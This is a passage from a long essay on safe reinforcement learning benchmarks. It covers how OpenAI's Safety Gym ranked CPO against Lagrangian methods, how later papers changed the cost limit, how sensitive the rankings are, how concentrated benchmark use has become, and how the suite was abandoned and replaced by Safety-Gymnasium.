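CPO earned more than three-quarters of PPO's reward but exceeded the limit by more than half as much as PPO did. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian nearly kept to the limit but gave up most of the reward. Under the scoring rule, both rank above CPO. Neither ranks above the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward and PPO-Lagrangian was slightly safer in training.

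Ray and colleagues also recommended a set of six environments, which needs about a fifth as many training steps, for laboratories with little computing power. On that set, TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and the lower cost rate (0.322 against 0.323), so it technically ranks higher. A laboratory that applied the rule strictly would therefore get a different result from the smaller set, because of a difference of 0.001 in cost rate.

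CPO's low rank depends heavily on the principle that any breach of the limit outweighs any amount of reward. If the score were instead the return minus the violation times a weight, unconstrained TRPO would come first at a weight of 0.5, with a score of 0.53. CPO would lead at a weight of 0.7, with 0.37, and TRPO-Lagrangian at a weight of 1, with 0.31. Ray and colleagues had good reasons for distrusting fixed penalties like these, and a safety benchmark that put TRPO first would be absurd, but CPO would come first for every weight between about 0.58 and 0.79.

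The results for Doggo show the drawback of putting safety strictly first. Ordinary PPO taught Doggo to walk and reach its goals. Both Lagrangian methods kept it close to the limit, but it made almost no progress on its tasks. CPO got it moving but exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which has no safety constraint. A robot that never moves can easily stay within a limit on unsafe steps, and the rule ranks it above a useful robot that averages 26 of them. Ray and colleagues concluded that safe walking needed more research, and did not present the Lagrangian results as a success.

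### Why CPO fell

CPO was attractive because Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, guaranteed that every policy during training, not only the last one, would come close to satisfying the limit. At each update, CPO uses data gathered with the current policy to estimate how nearby policies would perform. It then picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. It searches only nearby policies because the estimates become unreliable further away. If none of them meets the limit, CPO uses that update only to try to reduce the cost.

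The guarantee allows for errors in the estimates:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is how far the policy may move in one update, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count for less. ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action could cause in any single state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the new policy may exceed the limit by up to 140. But if no step costs more than 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so with these values the guarantee doesn't restrict the cost at all. Achiam and colleagues had also derived a stricter update that would keep to the limit, but its steps could be very small, so they built CPO as a practical approximation.

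Ray and colleagues report that approximation errors kept CPO from fully satisfying the limit in virtually all the Safety Gym environments, which they inferred were harder than the ones in earlier tests of CPO. The Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations, but they more or less kept to the limit. One plausible reason is that a Lagrangian method keeps raising its penalty as long as the measured cost is too high, whereas CPO calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update and can repeat the same mistake.

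This contradicted the 2017 result, as Ray and colleagues acknowledged. Their experiment left out a network that the 2017 team had used to predict failures and adjust the cost, so it was not an exact repeat. Still, Achiam co-wrote both papers and had no obvious motive to make his own method look bad.

Three seeds are few for a result like this. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods with 20 seeds each on their own safety tasks to test how much the number of seeds matters. With three seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval extended about 40 percent either side of the average score, and with five seeds about 22 percent. On two tasks, the first three runs gave similar scores by chance, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. If Safety Gym is similar, three seeds in one environment could not distinguish a return of 0.33 from one of 0.24, since 40 percent either side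 of 0.33 is roughly 0.20 to 0.46.

The averages in the table are more reliable than that, because each combines many runs (54 for the full set of environments and 18 for Doggo alone). CPO's violation was more than 20 times as large as either Lagrangian method's, and it was much larger for every robot and at both levels of difficulty. CPO's failure to keep the limit is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The order of the two Lagrangian methods is much less certain.

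More seeds would not correct for poor settings, however. Tomilin and colleagues took three PPO-based methods and lowered the setting that limits how far each update can change the policy from 0.3 to 0.1. The methods' rewards on a pushing task rose from 25–34 to about 81, and all three overtook another method that had been ahead of them. Poor settings could also have lowered CPO's results in 2019, when Ray and colleagues chose settings by hand.

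At least one later paper still relied on the old result. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) uses CPO and says one of the method's main advantages is that it generally enforces constraints better than primal-dual methods, which include the Lagrangian ones. It cites the 2017 paper for this, five years after Ray and colleagues found the opposite.

### How later papers changed the limit

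Ray and colleagues used a limit of 25 in their own experiments and gave no reason for the number. The limit is not part of Safety Gym's software, and they left the choice to whoever designs the system. Nothing about the tasks suggests that a robot stops getting safer once its cost falls to 25 steps, rather than to 10 or 50.

In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier work had used a cost limit of 25, but they set theirs to zero. They tested several methods on Safety Gym's Push tasks, with four seeds each. The Lagrangian methods did much worse than they had with the looser limit, and their training was too unstable to earn a reasonable reward. According to *SB-TRPO*, a limit of zero is so hard on these methods because they lower the penalty only when the cost is below the limit, and the cost is never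 negative. The penalty can therefore only go up, and if it gets too high, the robot stops attempting the task.

*SB-TRPO* also reran ten existing methods with a limit of zero, using five seeds on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. This time CPO had a lower average cost than either Lagrangian method on all seven tasks, although some of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. On the harder Goal task with the Point robot, CPO averaged 9.3 unsafe steps, TRPO-Lagrangian 17 and PPO-Lagrangian 42. But CPO's average reward was negative on five of the seven tasks, so it was the safest of the three and often the least useful, nearly the reverse of its position in 2019. The different limit may explain the change, but the code, training length and some of the tasks also differed.

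When *SB-TRPO* raised the limit from zero to 15, the existing methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. It argues that no positive limit is acceptable where an unsafe event would be a catastrophe, but it accepts such limits for costs like wear or battery use.

Li and colleagues instead gave each task its own limit. They allowed 5 unsafe steps on walking and running tasks, 20 on Goal, 35 on Push and 40 on Button. When they tried a uniform limit of 20, returns fell sharply on Push and Button, the two hardest tasks. The return of PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true cost, fell from 4.77 to 1.81 on Push and from 8.96 to 2.62 on Button. The return of their own method fell from 3.20 to 1.77 on Push and from 8.73 to 1.78 on Button. All the methods did so badly under the uniform limit that Li and colleagues considered the comparison uninformative.

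They describe setting higher limits for harder tasks as standard practice. This makes sense for comparing methods, since a test that they all pass or all fail can't separate them. But it is an odd definition of safety, because a collision is just as bad for a person in the robot's way whichever task the robot is doing. A robot is allowed to spend twice as many steps in collisions and danger zones while pressing buttons as while driving to a goal, because pressing buttons is harder.

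Tomilin and colleagues again used a cost limit of 25 in 2026, for a new suite that runs on graphics processors. In some of its tasks, the cost grows with the severity of the violation, such as how far a walking humanoid rises above a low ceiling, so the limit is no longer a count of unsafe steps. On the easiest levels of two tasks, PPO stayed under 25 even though it ignores cost. They also tested PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35 and found that tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it.

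Some later comparisons have given less weight to what happens during training. *SB-TRPO* explicitly sets safe exploration aside and assumes that any accidents will happen in a simulator or another controlled setting. Tomilin and colleagues ranked methods mainly by the final policy, but they also measured violations during training. Across all their tasks and levels, P3O most often earned the highest reward among methods that finished within the limit. But on the easiest level, where they compared four methods during training, P3O broke the limit more than the others on nearly every task where violations occurred. It might therefore suit a robot that trains in simulation but not one that has to learn on a factory floor.

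Ray and colleagues had provided a measure of safe exploration, so if later researchers neglected the problem, the scoring rule did not require them to.

### Limits at every step

A limit on average cost lets a robot make up for a bad episode with several good ones. A limit at every step does not. One version, which Ray and colleagues mention but did not use in their experiments, is

for every state s, E(c(s, a)) ≤ d

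where E is the average over the actions a that the policy might choose in that state. With costs of 0 or 1, this caps the probability of an unsafe step in each state separately.

If the cap is 0.025, any robot that stays within it will average at most 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, so it also passes the usual test. The erratic robot fails because it is unsafe at every step of its bad episodes. The steady robot passes only if it spreads its risk evenly. It fails if its 25 unsafe steps come from driving straight through a danger zone.

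Even this cap is loose for most real machines. If each step has an independent 2.5 percent chance of being unsafe, practically every 1,000-step episode will include an unsafe step. For 99 percent of episodes to have no unsafe steps, the chance per step would have to be about 0.001 percent. Average limits and step-by-step limits are equivalent only at zero, where both forbid all unsafe steps.

Limits that apply at every step suit different methods. Some check each action just before the robot takes it and replace a dangerous one with the nearest action they predict to be safe. Yang and colleagues use a planner that draws a path for the robot and keeps every point on it at least a set distance from every obstacle. The learning program only chooses where the robot should go next. With this method, the robot succeeded in more than half of its attempts at the hardest Push tasks, about 20 times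 the rate of the best competing method with similar safety.

The comparison was uneven because the planner requires the obstacles' locations and a list of dangerous objects, while the other methods had to learn from the costs. It is reasonable to assume this information is available on a robot with good sensors and a known list of hazards. A method that learns only from costs has to make mistakes. An average limit of 25 allows some of them, but a limit of zero favors methods with built-in knowledge.

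Ray and colleagues also noted that methods that correct actions can be sensitive to how the software represents the robot's controls, such as how far the robot moves for a given command. They set Safety Gym's controls using a mixture of hand-tuning and MuJoCo's default values, and warned that it was unclear whether these were the best choices. A method could therefore do badly on the suite for reasons unrelated to its approach to safety.

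Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied many kinds of limit, including limits at every step, and say they used average cost because it is the most popular. That choice makes their results easy to compare with earlier ones, but readers can learn little from the new suite's first results about how the same methods would rank under a different kind of limit.

### Two versions of the Hopper

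Small details of an environment can change a ranking even when safety is not involved. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared the OpenAI Gym and DeepMind Control Suite versions of the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. Both versions run on MuJoCo, so the physics engine cannot explain any difference between them.

The DeepMind Hopper has an extra joint in its torso. Its reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Once it falls, it gets no reward, but the episode continues for the full 1,000 steps. In Gym, the episode ends as soon as the robot falls.

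Voelcker and colleagues tested three reinforcement learning methods with 30 seeds each. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn to predict how the environment will respond. In Gym, MBPO and ALM did at least as well as SAC. On the DeepMind version, SAC performed poorly but made some progress, while MBPO and ALM earned no reward. A researcher who had only one of these sets of results would probably choose whether to recommend learning a model of the environment based on which set it was. Either recommendation would be too general, since Voelcker and colleagues note that TD-MPC2, which also learns a model, does well on the DeepMind version.

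The researchers suspected that the difference came from ending the episode after a fall, so they tested a version of Gym's Hopper in which the episode continues. MBPO did worse, but SAC and ALM scored about the same as before. The rule about falls therefore explains at most part of the change in ranking.

The rule that ends an episode when the robot falls mattered more for a fourth method, DIAYN, which learns without any reward. DIAYN tries to produce a range of behaviours that a second network can tell apart. In the original Gym experiments, the robot learned several ways of moving. On the DeepMind version, it dropped into various poses and stayed there, because still poses are easy to tell apart and falling over did not end the episode. DIAYN's apparent ability to discover skills in Gym therefore came partly from the rule about falling.

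Voelcker and colleagues admit that different results may not be surprising when the two environments have different bodies and sensors. They also tested only one robot. All four methods had first appeared in papers that used the Gym version, so their inventors may have fitted them to it. But researchers routinely treat Hopper scores as evidence about legged robots in general, and these scores did not carry over even to another version of the Hopper.

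The study did not include a safety suite, a cost or a constrained method. It is still relevant to Safety Gym, whose designers also had to decide how to scale the reward, when to end an episode and what the robot can sense. They also had to define the cost, and users have to choose a limit on it, so a ranking can depend on more details. CPO's record suggests that rankings do depend on them, since it beat a primal-dual method on the 2017 tasks but lost to two primal-dual methods on Safety Gym.

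A fairly cheap experiment could test this directly. Safety Gym and Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym both have tasks where a robot must reach a goal without hitting things. Researchers could run the same constrained methods on both, with the same limit, at least ten seeds and equal tuning effort, and compare how the methods rank on each.

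## How Safety Gym became the standard test

OpenAI could not require researchers to use Safety Gym, so the suite could affect the field's choice of methods only if researchers chose to adopt it. They did so for several reasons, some easier to document than others.

### Scores to beat and code to run

Ray and colleagues' 2019 paper gave scores for five methods on all 18 constrained environments, and OpenAI published the code for both the environments and the methods. A researcher with a new idea could download everything, run the old methods next to the new one and put the results in one table. With home-made tasks, the researcher would have had to build the environments, adapt and tune the older methods, and convince readers that the comparison was fair. The cancer researchers Fujimura studied took up their standardized package for much the same reason.

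Researchers still use the methods from 2019 as baselines. In 2025, *SB-TRPO* compared its method with TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian and credited both to Ray and colleagues, although the idea of an adjustable penalty is far older.

Other groups then built libraries of methods. Gu and colleagues published code for the major safe RL algorithms, with tutorials, alongside their survey. OmniSafe, a library from 2023, puts many methods behind a common interface and runs them on the tasks of Safety-Gymnasium. Jiaming Ji led both OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium. Each library makes it easier to keep defining safety as a limit on cost, because researchers can immediately compare a new method with those already included. A researcher who preferred another definition of safety, such as reversibility, would get much less help.

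Students who start with a survey pick up a test along with the definitions, and surveys point them to Safety Gym. Gu and colleagues made the choice of benchmarks one of the five main questions of their survey, and their introduction names five suites as examples. Three of these are for several agents acting at once, and AI Safety Gridworlds consists of small grid worlds, so Safety Gym is the only example with a single robot that moves continuously. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, also set out to summarise the popular benchmarks for each of their topics, including safety.

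OpenAI's name probably helped too. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers gain credibility by competing on a widely recognised dataset, even if a more specialised one would suit their problem better. But the effect of OpenAI's fame is hard to separate from that of Safety Gym's early start. Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym, for example, came from a less famous source and was also released later, in 2022, when Safety Gym already had more than two years of published results.

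The role of reviewers is the least documented. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues write in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that every machine-learning researcher will eventually have a reviewer complain that a paper lacks results on a particular dataset. There is no written rule about which tests are acceptable, so researchers learn to choose tests that reviewers are unlikely to question. This very likely happens in safe RL too. It would be fairly easy to check by counting how often reviewers asked for Safety Gym, because the conference ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers.

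### The suite's descendants in recent papers

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 run their experiments on Safety Gym's tasks or on newer versions of them, including *SB-TRPO* and the studies of learning safety from feedback by Li and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues. These are only examples, so they can't show what share of the field uses the suite.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compared a new method with eight older ones on MuJoCo tasks in which a robot has to move without going too fast. (Safety-Gymnasium has a family of such tasks, which the original suite did not.) Their method improves on earlier ones that add a penalty to the learning objective, such as P3O. In P3O, the penalty is zero until the expected cost goes over the limit, so the robot has no reason to keep its distance from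 the limit. Hazra and colleagues use this function instead:

penalty(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and α(e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

Here x is roughly the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and α sets the largest possible bonus for being under it. With α = 1, a robot 1 unit under the limit gets a bonus of 0.63, and one 5 units under gets 0.99. The robot gains some bonus by staying clear of the limit but very little extra by being extremely cautious.

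This is a sensible improvement, and a shared list of earlier methods made the gap easy to see. It is also a small change to an existing solution to a known problem. The five methods of 2019 were all versions or close relatives of TRPO or PPO, and so are the eight that Hazra and colleagues chose for comparison. Safety Gym may not be responsible for that, since these methods are popular throughout RL.

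The cost limit of 25 began as an unexplained choice in Ray and colleagues' experiments. When *SB-TRPO* describes earlier work, it gives 25 as the limit "in Safety Gymnasium" and cites the 2023 paper on that suite. A setting from one experiment had apparently come to be treated as part of the test. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, make a similar complaint about AI benchmarks in general, which they say often come out of arbitrary processes and are later taken for accurate measures. *SB-TRPO* sets the limit to zero but still uses the tasks.

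### How concentrated the use of benchmarks is

Koch and colleagues measured how heavily machine learning researchers rely on a few datasets. In June 2021 they downloaded Papers With Code, a public catalogue run by Facebook's AI laboratory. Their main analysis covers 133 research communities, each working on one kind of task, such as recognising faces. Together these communities used 2,063 datasets in 26,691 papers.

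The measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

xᵢ is the number of times the community's papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets, and x̄ is the average use per dataset. Koch and colleagues then multiplied G by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if every dataset gets equal use and 1 if a single dataset gets all of it. Suppose a community has four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each. G is 0.45, and the correction raises it to 0.60. That was the median for a community in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each community, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though the rise was weaker in research on language.

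A shortage of alternatives doesn't explain this. In the median community, 62.5 percent of the datasets in use were made for its own task, yet datasets from other tasks accounted for 57.8 percent of use. Researchers were building datasets for their own problems, but their colleagues mostly used better-known ones. In image generation, only 7.5 percent of papers tested on a dataset made for generating images. If safe RL works the same way, someone who releases a suite about a neglected kind of harm can't count on anyone using it.

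Koch and colleagues also traced 43,140 uses of datasets to the institutions that had introduced them. Datasets from twelve institutions, most of them Western, accounted for more than half of those uses. The worry is that a few wealthy organisations may set the research agenda by deciding what everyone measures. Koch and colleagues say they did not test whether this happens.

The catalogue contained only 59 percent of the papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020, although those papers had received 89 percent of the citations. The study gives separate figures for vision, language and general methodology but none for RL. It is also about datasets, which have different costs from simulators. Labelling a million photographs is expensive, while a program can rearrange obstacles on a floor indefinitely. That should make it easier to start a rival to Safety Gym than to ImageNet,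 the best-known collection of labelled photographs, though the rival would still lack a history of published scores.

### From a shared test to a single approach

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) examine how this reliance on benchmarks affected the range of ideas in AI. They use "epistemic monoculture" to mean a field that pursues one approach and judges it by one value. They interviewed 45 people, read archives and counted keywords in 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018.

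The story of benchmarks begins in the mid-1980s at DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had spent heavily on AI and struggled to tell what the money had achieved. Its managers set up competitions in which every team's program transcribed the same unseen recordings, and the most accurate won. In the first, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules. The next year it won easily. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", so the benchmark at first made the field more open to an unfashionable idea.

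Through the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods were about equally accurate. Reviewers and theorists also cared about other qualities, such as simplicity and the ability to learn from little data. Then a neural network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a huge margin. From 2013, the number of papers on neural networks rose sharply. The number on other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

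Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarking. If a paper needs the highest score to get published, the safest plan is to make a small change to the method that currently scores highest. They also point to graphics chips, larger datasets and technology companies' money. A simpler explanation is that neural networks were better, and their record since then makes it hard to argue that researchers backed the wrong approach. Koch and Peterson themselves say that AI made its most dramatic progress after outsiders imposed narrow tests on it, and largely because of those tests.

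This history mainly covers speech, language and images, so its relevance to safe RL is indirect. One difference seems important: someone who dictates a letter wants the words transcribed correctly, and the DARPA contests scored almost exactly that, but nobody wants a robot that averages 25 unsafe steps in a simulated room. The further a score is from what people want, the less a field gains by concentrating on it.

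### Different tasks, different winners

Dehghani and colleagues studied what they call the benchmark lottery, in which a method can rank first because of the tasks that happen to be in the test.

The paper's clearest example is SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. It recalculates the ranking of about 55 models for different selections of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of them differed on the order of the top three.

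One of their cases comes from RL, though not from safe RL. *RL Unplugged* is a suite for offline RL, in which an agent learns only from recordings and never explores. Dehghani and colleagues compared seven methods on 46 Atari games and 9 simulated control tasks. For each task they calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the ranking on that task and the overall ranking:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

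The measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It averaged about 0.49 for the Atari games and 0.54 for the control tasks. Seven methods make 21 pairs, so on a typical task roughly 16 pairs were in the same order as in the overall ranking and 5 were reversed. The result doesn't apply directly to Safety Gym, because these agents had no costs or limits to respect. But a safety suite involves all the same choices of task plus several more, so its rankings are unlikely to be steadier.

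A popular test can also favour one type of method on nearly all its tasks. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve comparing two pieces of text, which suits models with a built-in mechanism for relating texts. Safety Gym's constrained tasks also share a format, in which the robot can sense each danger directly, each step in contact with a danger adds a cost of 1, and only the average cost counts. A method that suits this format will score well on most of the 18 environments, so a high average over them is weaker evidence of all-round ability than it would be if the environments differed more.

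Chance makes benchmark comparisons even less reliable. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above leaderboard rank, cites evidence that differences between random seeds can outweigh a reported gain. Dehghani and colleagues worry most about new approaches. These have to compete with methods that many people have spent years tuning to the same tasks, and they may lose for that reason alone.

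### The case for a shared test

Having no standard is also bad for a field, and Dehghani and colleagues give examples. Hundreds of papers have tested RL methods on Atari games, but some used 49 games and others 57. Some ended a training episode when the player lost a life, others only when the game ended. Papers on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, use different measures of success, and in one case changing the measure changed how the same methods ranked. When researchers can choose the test, they tend to choose one that suits their method, often without meaning to. Safe RL was in roughly this state before 2019, according to Ray and colleagues.

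A common test also exposes weak methods sooner. Dehghani and colleagues cite a study that attributed a decade of stagnation in information retrieval, the science behind search engines, to the habit of comparing new methods with poor baselines. Each paper reported an improvement, but the field hardly advanced. In safe RL, tests on Safety Gym made it obvious that CPO failed to stay within the limit. Without a common test, people might have believed the theory behind CPO for much longer.

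Koch and colleagues point out that shared tests make it easier to join a field, because a rich institution pays to build the test and everyone else can use it. Hazra and Dey, at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, could compare their method with eight others without first designing a set of robots. For Safety Gym, this advantage was smaller while MuJoCo still required a paid license.

Outsiders can also benefit from a shared benchmark because a reviewer can dismiss an unfamiliar argument more easily than a large win on a familiar test. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that neural networks carried a stigma until they achieved striking results on a benchmark everyone understood. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without ImageNet. Something similar happened with the statistical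 speech models of 1987.

Benchmarks have also held up better than statistical theory would predict, as *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes. The traditional advice was to keep test data locked away, because people who see the results repeatedly will start fitting their methods to the test. Machine-learning researchers instead put the data online for anyone to use.

These are strong arguments for a common test, but not for Safety Gym's particular tasks. CPO would probably have failed just as visibly on a different suite of similar difficulty. Most of the benefits would also remain if the field had three or four standard suites with different kinds of harm, though each paper would need more computing time. The arguments are weakest when a field has one suite and everyone treats its definition of safety as settled.

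### What a Safety Gym score can support

Psychologists have long had to ask what a test score says about a person, and they call the study of that question validity theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply it to machine learning. Their basic formula is

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for some further assumptions, and I for the conclusion. Scores never support a broad conclusion without such assumptions, and a broader conclusion needs more of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish five kinds of inference. They had prediction in mind, such as labelling photographs, so the versions below extend their scheme to Safety Gym:

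| Inference | Example for Safety Gym | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The method that did best on Goal would do best on new layouts of Goal | Enough runs, and settings that nobody fitted to the test results |
| Extrapolation | It would also do best on other safety suites | Rankings that hold up across tasks, robots and cost limits |
| Conceptualisation | It is the best method for safe exploration | Tasks that cover the main kinds of harm, and a score that reflects safety |
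| Predictability | All methods failed on a task, so no method could succeed | Very different methods, ample training and adequate sensors |
| Decision | A factory should use the method | A limit that fits the real stakes, fairness to those affected and no bad side effects |

Safety Gym is well suited to testing whether results hold on new cases of the same tasks. The software makes a new layout for every episode, so researchers can't run out of fresh test cases as they can with photographs. The usual weaknesses are that studies use few random seeds and that researchers have spent years tuning their methods on the same few tasks.

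The best defence of Safety Gym is that its rankings are stable even if its scores are not, but this is unproven. There is better evidence for ImageNet. When researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, models did 11 to 14 percent worse on the new photographs, but their order stayed the same. Other studies found that ImageNet's rankings largely carry over to different collections of images. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is a fair guide to which model is better but a poor guide to how often it will be wrong. By contrast, CPO was less safe than the Lagrangian methods in 2019 but safer in *SB-TRPO*'s experiments, though these differed in the limit and other details.

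Conceptualisation looks weaker still, because the standard tasks consist almost entirely of obstacles and no-go areas. A high rank is some evidence that a method can steer around hazards the robot can sense, but very little evidence that it can avoid permanent damage or harm that the designer forgot to include. On predictability, all the constrained methods did badly with Doggo, the four-legged robot, in 2019, but three closely related methods with hand-picked settings are far too few to show that safe walking is infeasible.

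A factory manager would need all of this and a reason to accept the limit. The manager can choose a different limit, but most published scores will be for a limit someone else chose. Researchers who use a suite they did not build have the same problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that such users have little control over whether the conditions for a sound inference hold, and they want a benchmark's maintainers to stay in close contact with its users.

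## The abandonment of Safety Gym and what its successors kept

Freiesleben and Zezulka want a benchmark's maintainers to stay in close contact with its users. Safety Gym had no maintainers left by the spring of 2023 at the latest. Other groups then built replacements, and they paid no licence fee and didn't need OpenAI's permission to change anything. If the fee or OpenAI's control had kept the field's definition of safety narrow, these replacements should define safety more broadly.

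### How OpenAI's support ended

When OpenAI announced Safety Gym in November 2019, it seemed to be planning years of work on the project. It invited researchers to join the team and suggested that governments might one day use measurements like Safety Gym's to set safety standards.

Eleven months later the company gave up robotics research. A spokesperson quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* said OpenAI had moved the team to other projects, and cited RL with human feedback as an example of an approach that was progressing faster. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said a shortage of data had held robotics back. *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) connects the decision with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. By June 2024 OpenAI was hiring for robotics again, this time to train large language models for its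 partners' robots.

Safety Gym relied on *mujoco-py*, a Python wrapper for MuJoCo maintained by OpenAI's robotics team. Alex Ray, the Safety Gym paper's first author, was also one of the wrapper's main programmers. Ji and colleagues date the wrapper's last update to 19 November 2021, a month after DeepMind made MuJoCo free. OpenAI later labelled it "deprecated" and directed new users to DeepMind's official Python bindings. This was reasonable, since DeepMind owned the engine and was better placed to maintain a wrapper, but nobody adapted Safety Gym to the new bindings.

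OpenAI put a notice on Safety Gym's page saying that it expected no further updates. Ecosyste.ms dates the project's last change to 2 April 2023, so the notice must have been there by then. The starter code, which contains the five learning methods from 2019, has the same status, according to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents by openai*.

People kept using the wrapper long after OpenAI stopped working on it. In March 2026, Ecosyste.ms counted about 46,800 downloads in a month and 1,340 software projects that depended on it. Many downloads are automated, so the number of people using it is certainly smaller. According to Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI made the wrapper read-only between 10 and 30 May 2026. It also made *Gym Retro*, another of its old RL projects, read-only on 29 May, so it was probably making its old projects read-only in general.

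### How an unmaintained suite breaks

Safety Gym's code still does what it did in 2019, but changes in the software around it make it increasingly hard to install and use on a new computer.

Safety Gym requires a version of mujoco-py from October 2019, which worked with MuJoCo 2.0, released in 2018. DeepMind's free release was MuJoCo 2.1, so a researcher installing Safety Gym has to find the older engine or edit the requirement, which may break other code that depends on the old version.

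Next, the computer must compile part of the wrapper and link it to the engine. Ji and colleagues complain that this works only with particular versions of the GCC compiler. The standard Mac compiler lacks a feature the wrapper needs, and a Linux user may have to install several graphics libraries and connect one of them by hand. OpenAI had already dropped support for Windows. By contrast, a single command installs both DeepMind's bindings and the engine, according to MuJoCo's *Python Bindings*.

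A researcher who gets this far may find that Safety Gym is no longer compatible with the learning program. Its "step" command returns four values, including a flag for the end of the episode. In version 0.26, Gym's new maintainers split that flag into two, one for a real ending, such as a fall, and one for running out of time. A program written for the new interface is written to read five values, so it stops with an error when "step" returns four.

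Converting the old flag takes some care. Many learning methods estimate the future cost of a state from the cost of the next step plus the estimate for the state after it:

estimate = c + γV(next state), if time ran out

estimate = c, if the episode really ended

Here c is the cost of the step, V is the current estimate of later costs and γ is the discount factor. If c is 0, γ is 0.99 and V is 5, the estimate is 4.95 if time ran out and 0 if the episode really ended. Safety Gym's episodes end because time runs out, so a programmer who treats its end-of-episode flag as a real ending trains the robot to expect no costs after step 1,000. Two laboratories could handle the flag differently without noticing.

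Many users get round such problems by keeping a modified copy of the suite. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes its own Safety Gym in its code (listed on uithub), based on a version that another project had altered to speed up training. The paper tests every older method on the same copy, which makes its comparison fair, but readers can't safely compare its scores with those from a different copy.

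The learning methods also differ between implementations. Ji and colleagues compared their SafePO library with OpenAI's starter code and with Sven Gronauer's RL-Safety-Algorithms library. These are the averages for four navigation tasks, each with a limit of 25 unsafe steps. Rewards are scaled so that PPO trained without regard to cost scores 1.

| Code | CPO, reward | CPO, unsafe steps | TRPO-Lagrangian, reward | TRPO-Lagrangian, unsafe steps |
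|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's starter code | 0.70 | 70 | 0.40 | 23 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.18 | 62 | 0.26 | 20 |
| SafePO | 0.44 | 38 | 0.44 | 27 |

TRPO-Lagrangian is safer than CPO in all three, which matches the 2019 finding. But CPO exceeds the limit by 45 steps with OpenAI's code and by 13 with SafePO, and its reward varies by a factor of almost four. A new method that earned a reward of 0.5 with 30 unsafe steps would look like a breakthrough compared with some of these figures and a small improvement compared with others. Ji and colleagues had an interest in making their own library look good, though they say they checked each method against its original paper.

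### How Gym found new maintainers

OpenAI also neglected Gym, the general RL toolkit whose interface Safety Gym uses. According to the Farama Foundation (2022), a nonprofit set up by the volunteers who took over Gym, OpenAI put little into the toolkit after its release, and nobody was maintaining it by late 2020. OpenAI gave the volunteers control in early 2021, when Gym often failed to install. They repaired it, wrote its first full documentation website and changed the interface.

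In October 2022 Gym's maintainers moved to a copy, Gymnasium, so that an independent body would control the software. Projects that were up to date with Gym could switch by changing one line of code. The foundation understood that OpenAI had no plans for Gym, so it seemed unlikely that the field would split between two separately developed versions. Gymnasium was still receiving changes in late August 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms.

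Many more people needed Gym than Safety Gym. The foundation counted more than 43 million installations of Gym and 32,000 projects that used it. It also adopted several other popular suites, but its announcement lists no safety suite among them. Safety Gym was the standard test in its field, but the field was apparently too small to attract the same kind of help.

The new maintainers who rescued Gym also made things worse for Safety Gym by changing Gym's interface. They had good reasons, and a suite that was still maintained could have adapted.

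### Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues, at Peking University, began publishing the code of Safety-Gymnasium in January 2023. They wanted researchers to be able to install the suite with one command and focus on learning methods. They removed mujoco-py and connected the suite directly to MuJoCo, which doubled its rendering speed on a CPU. In a footnote, they say they do not mean to attack Safety Gym, which inspired their work.

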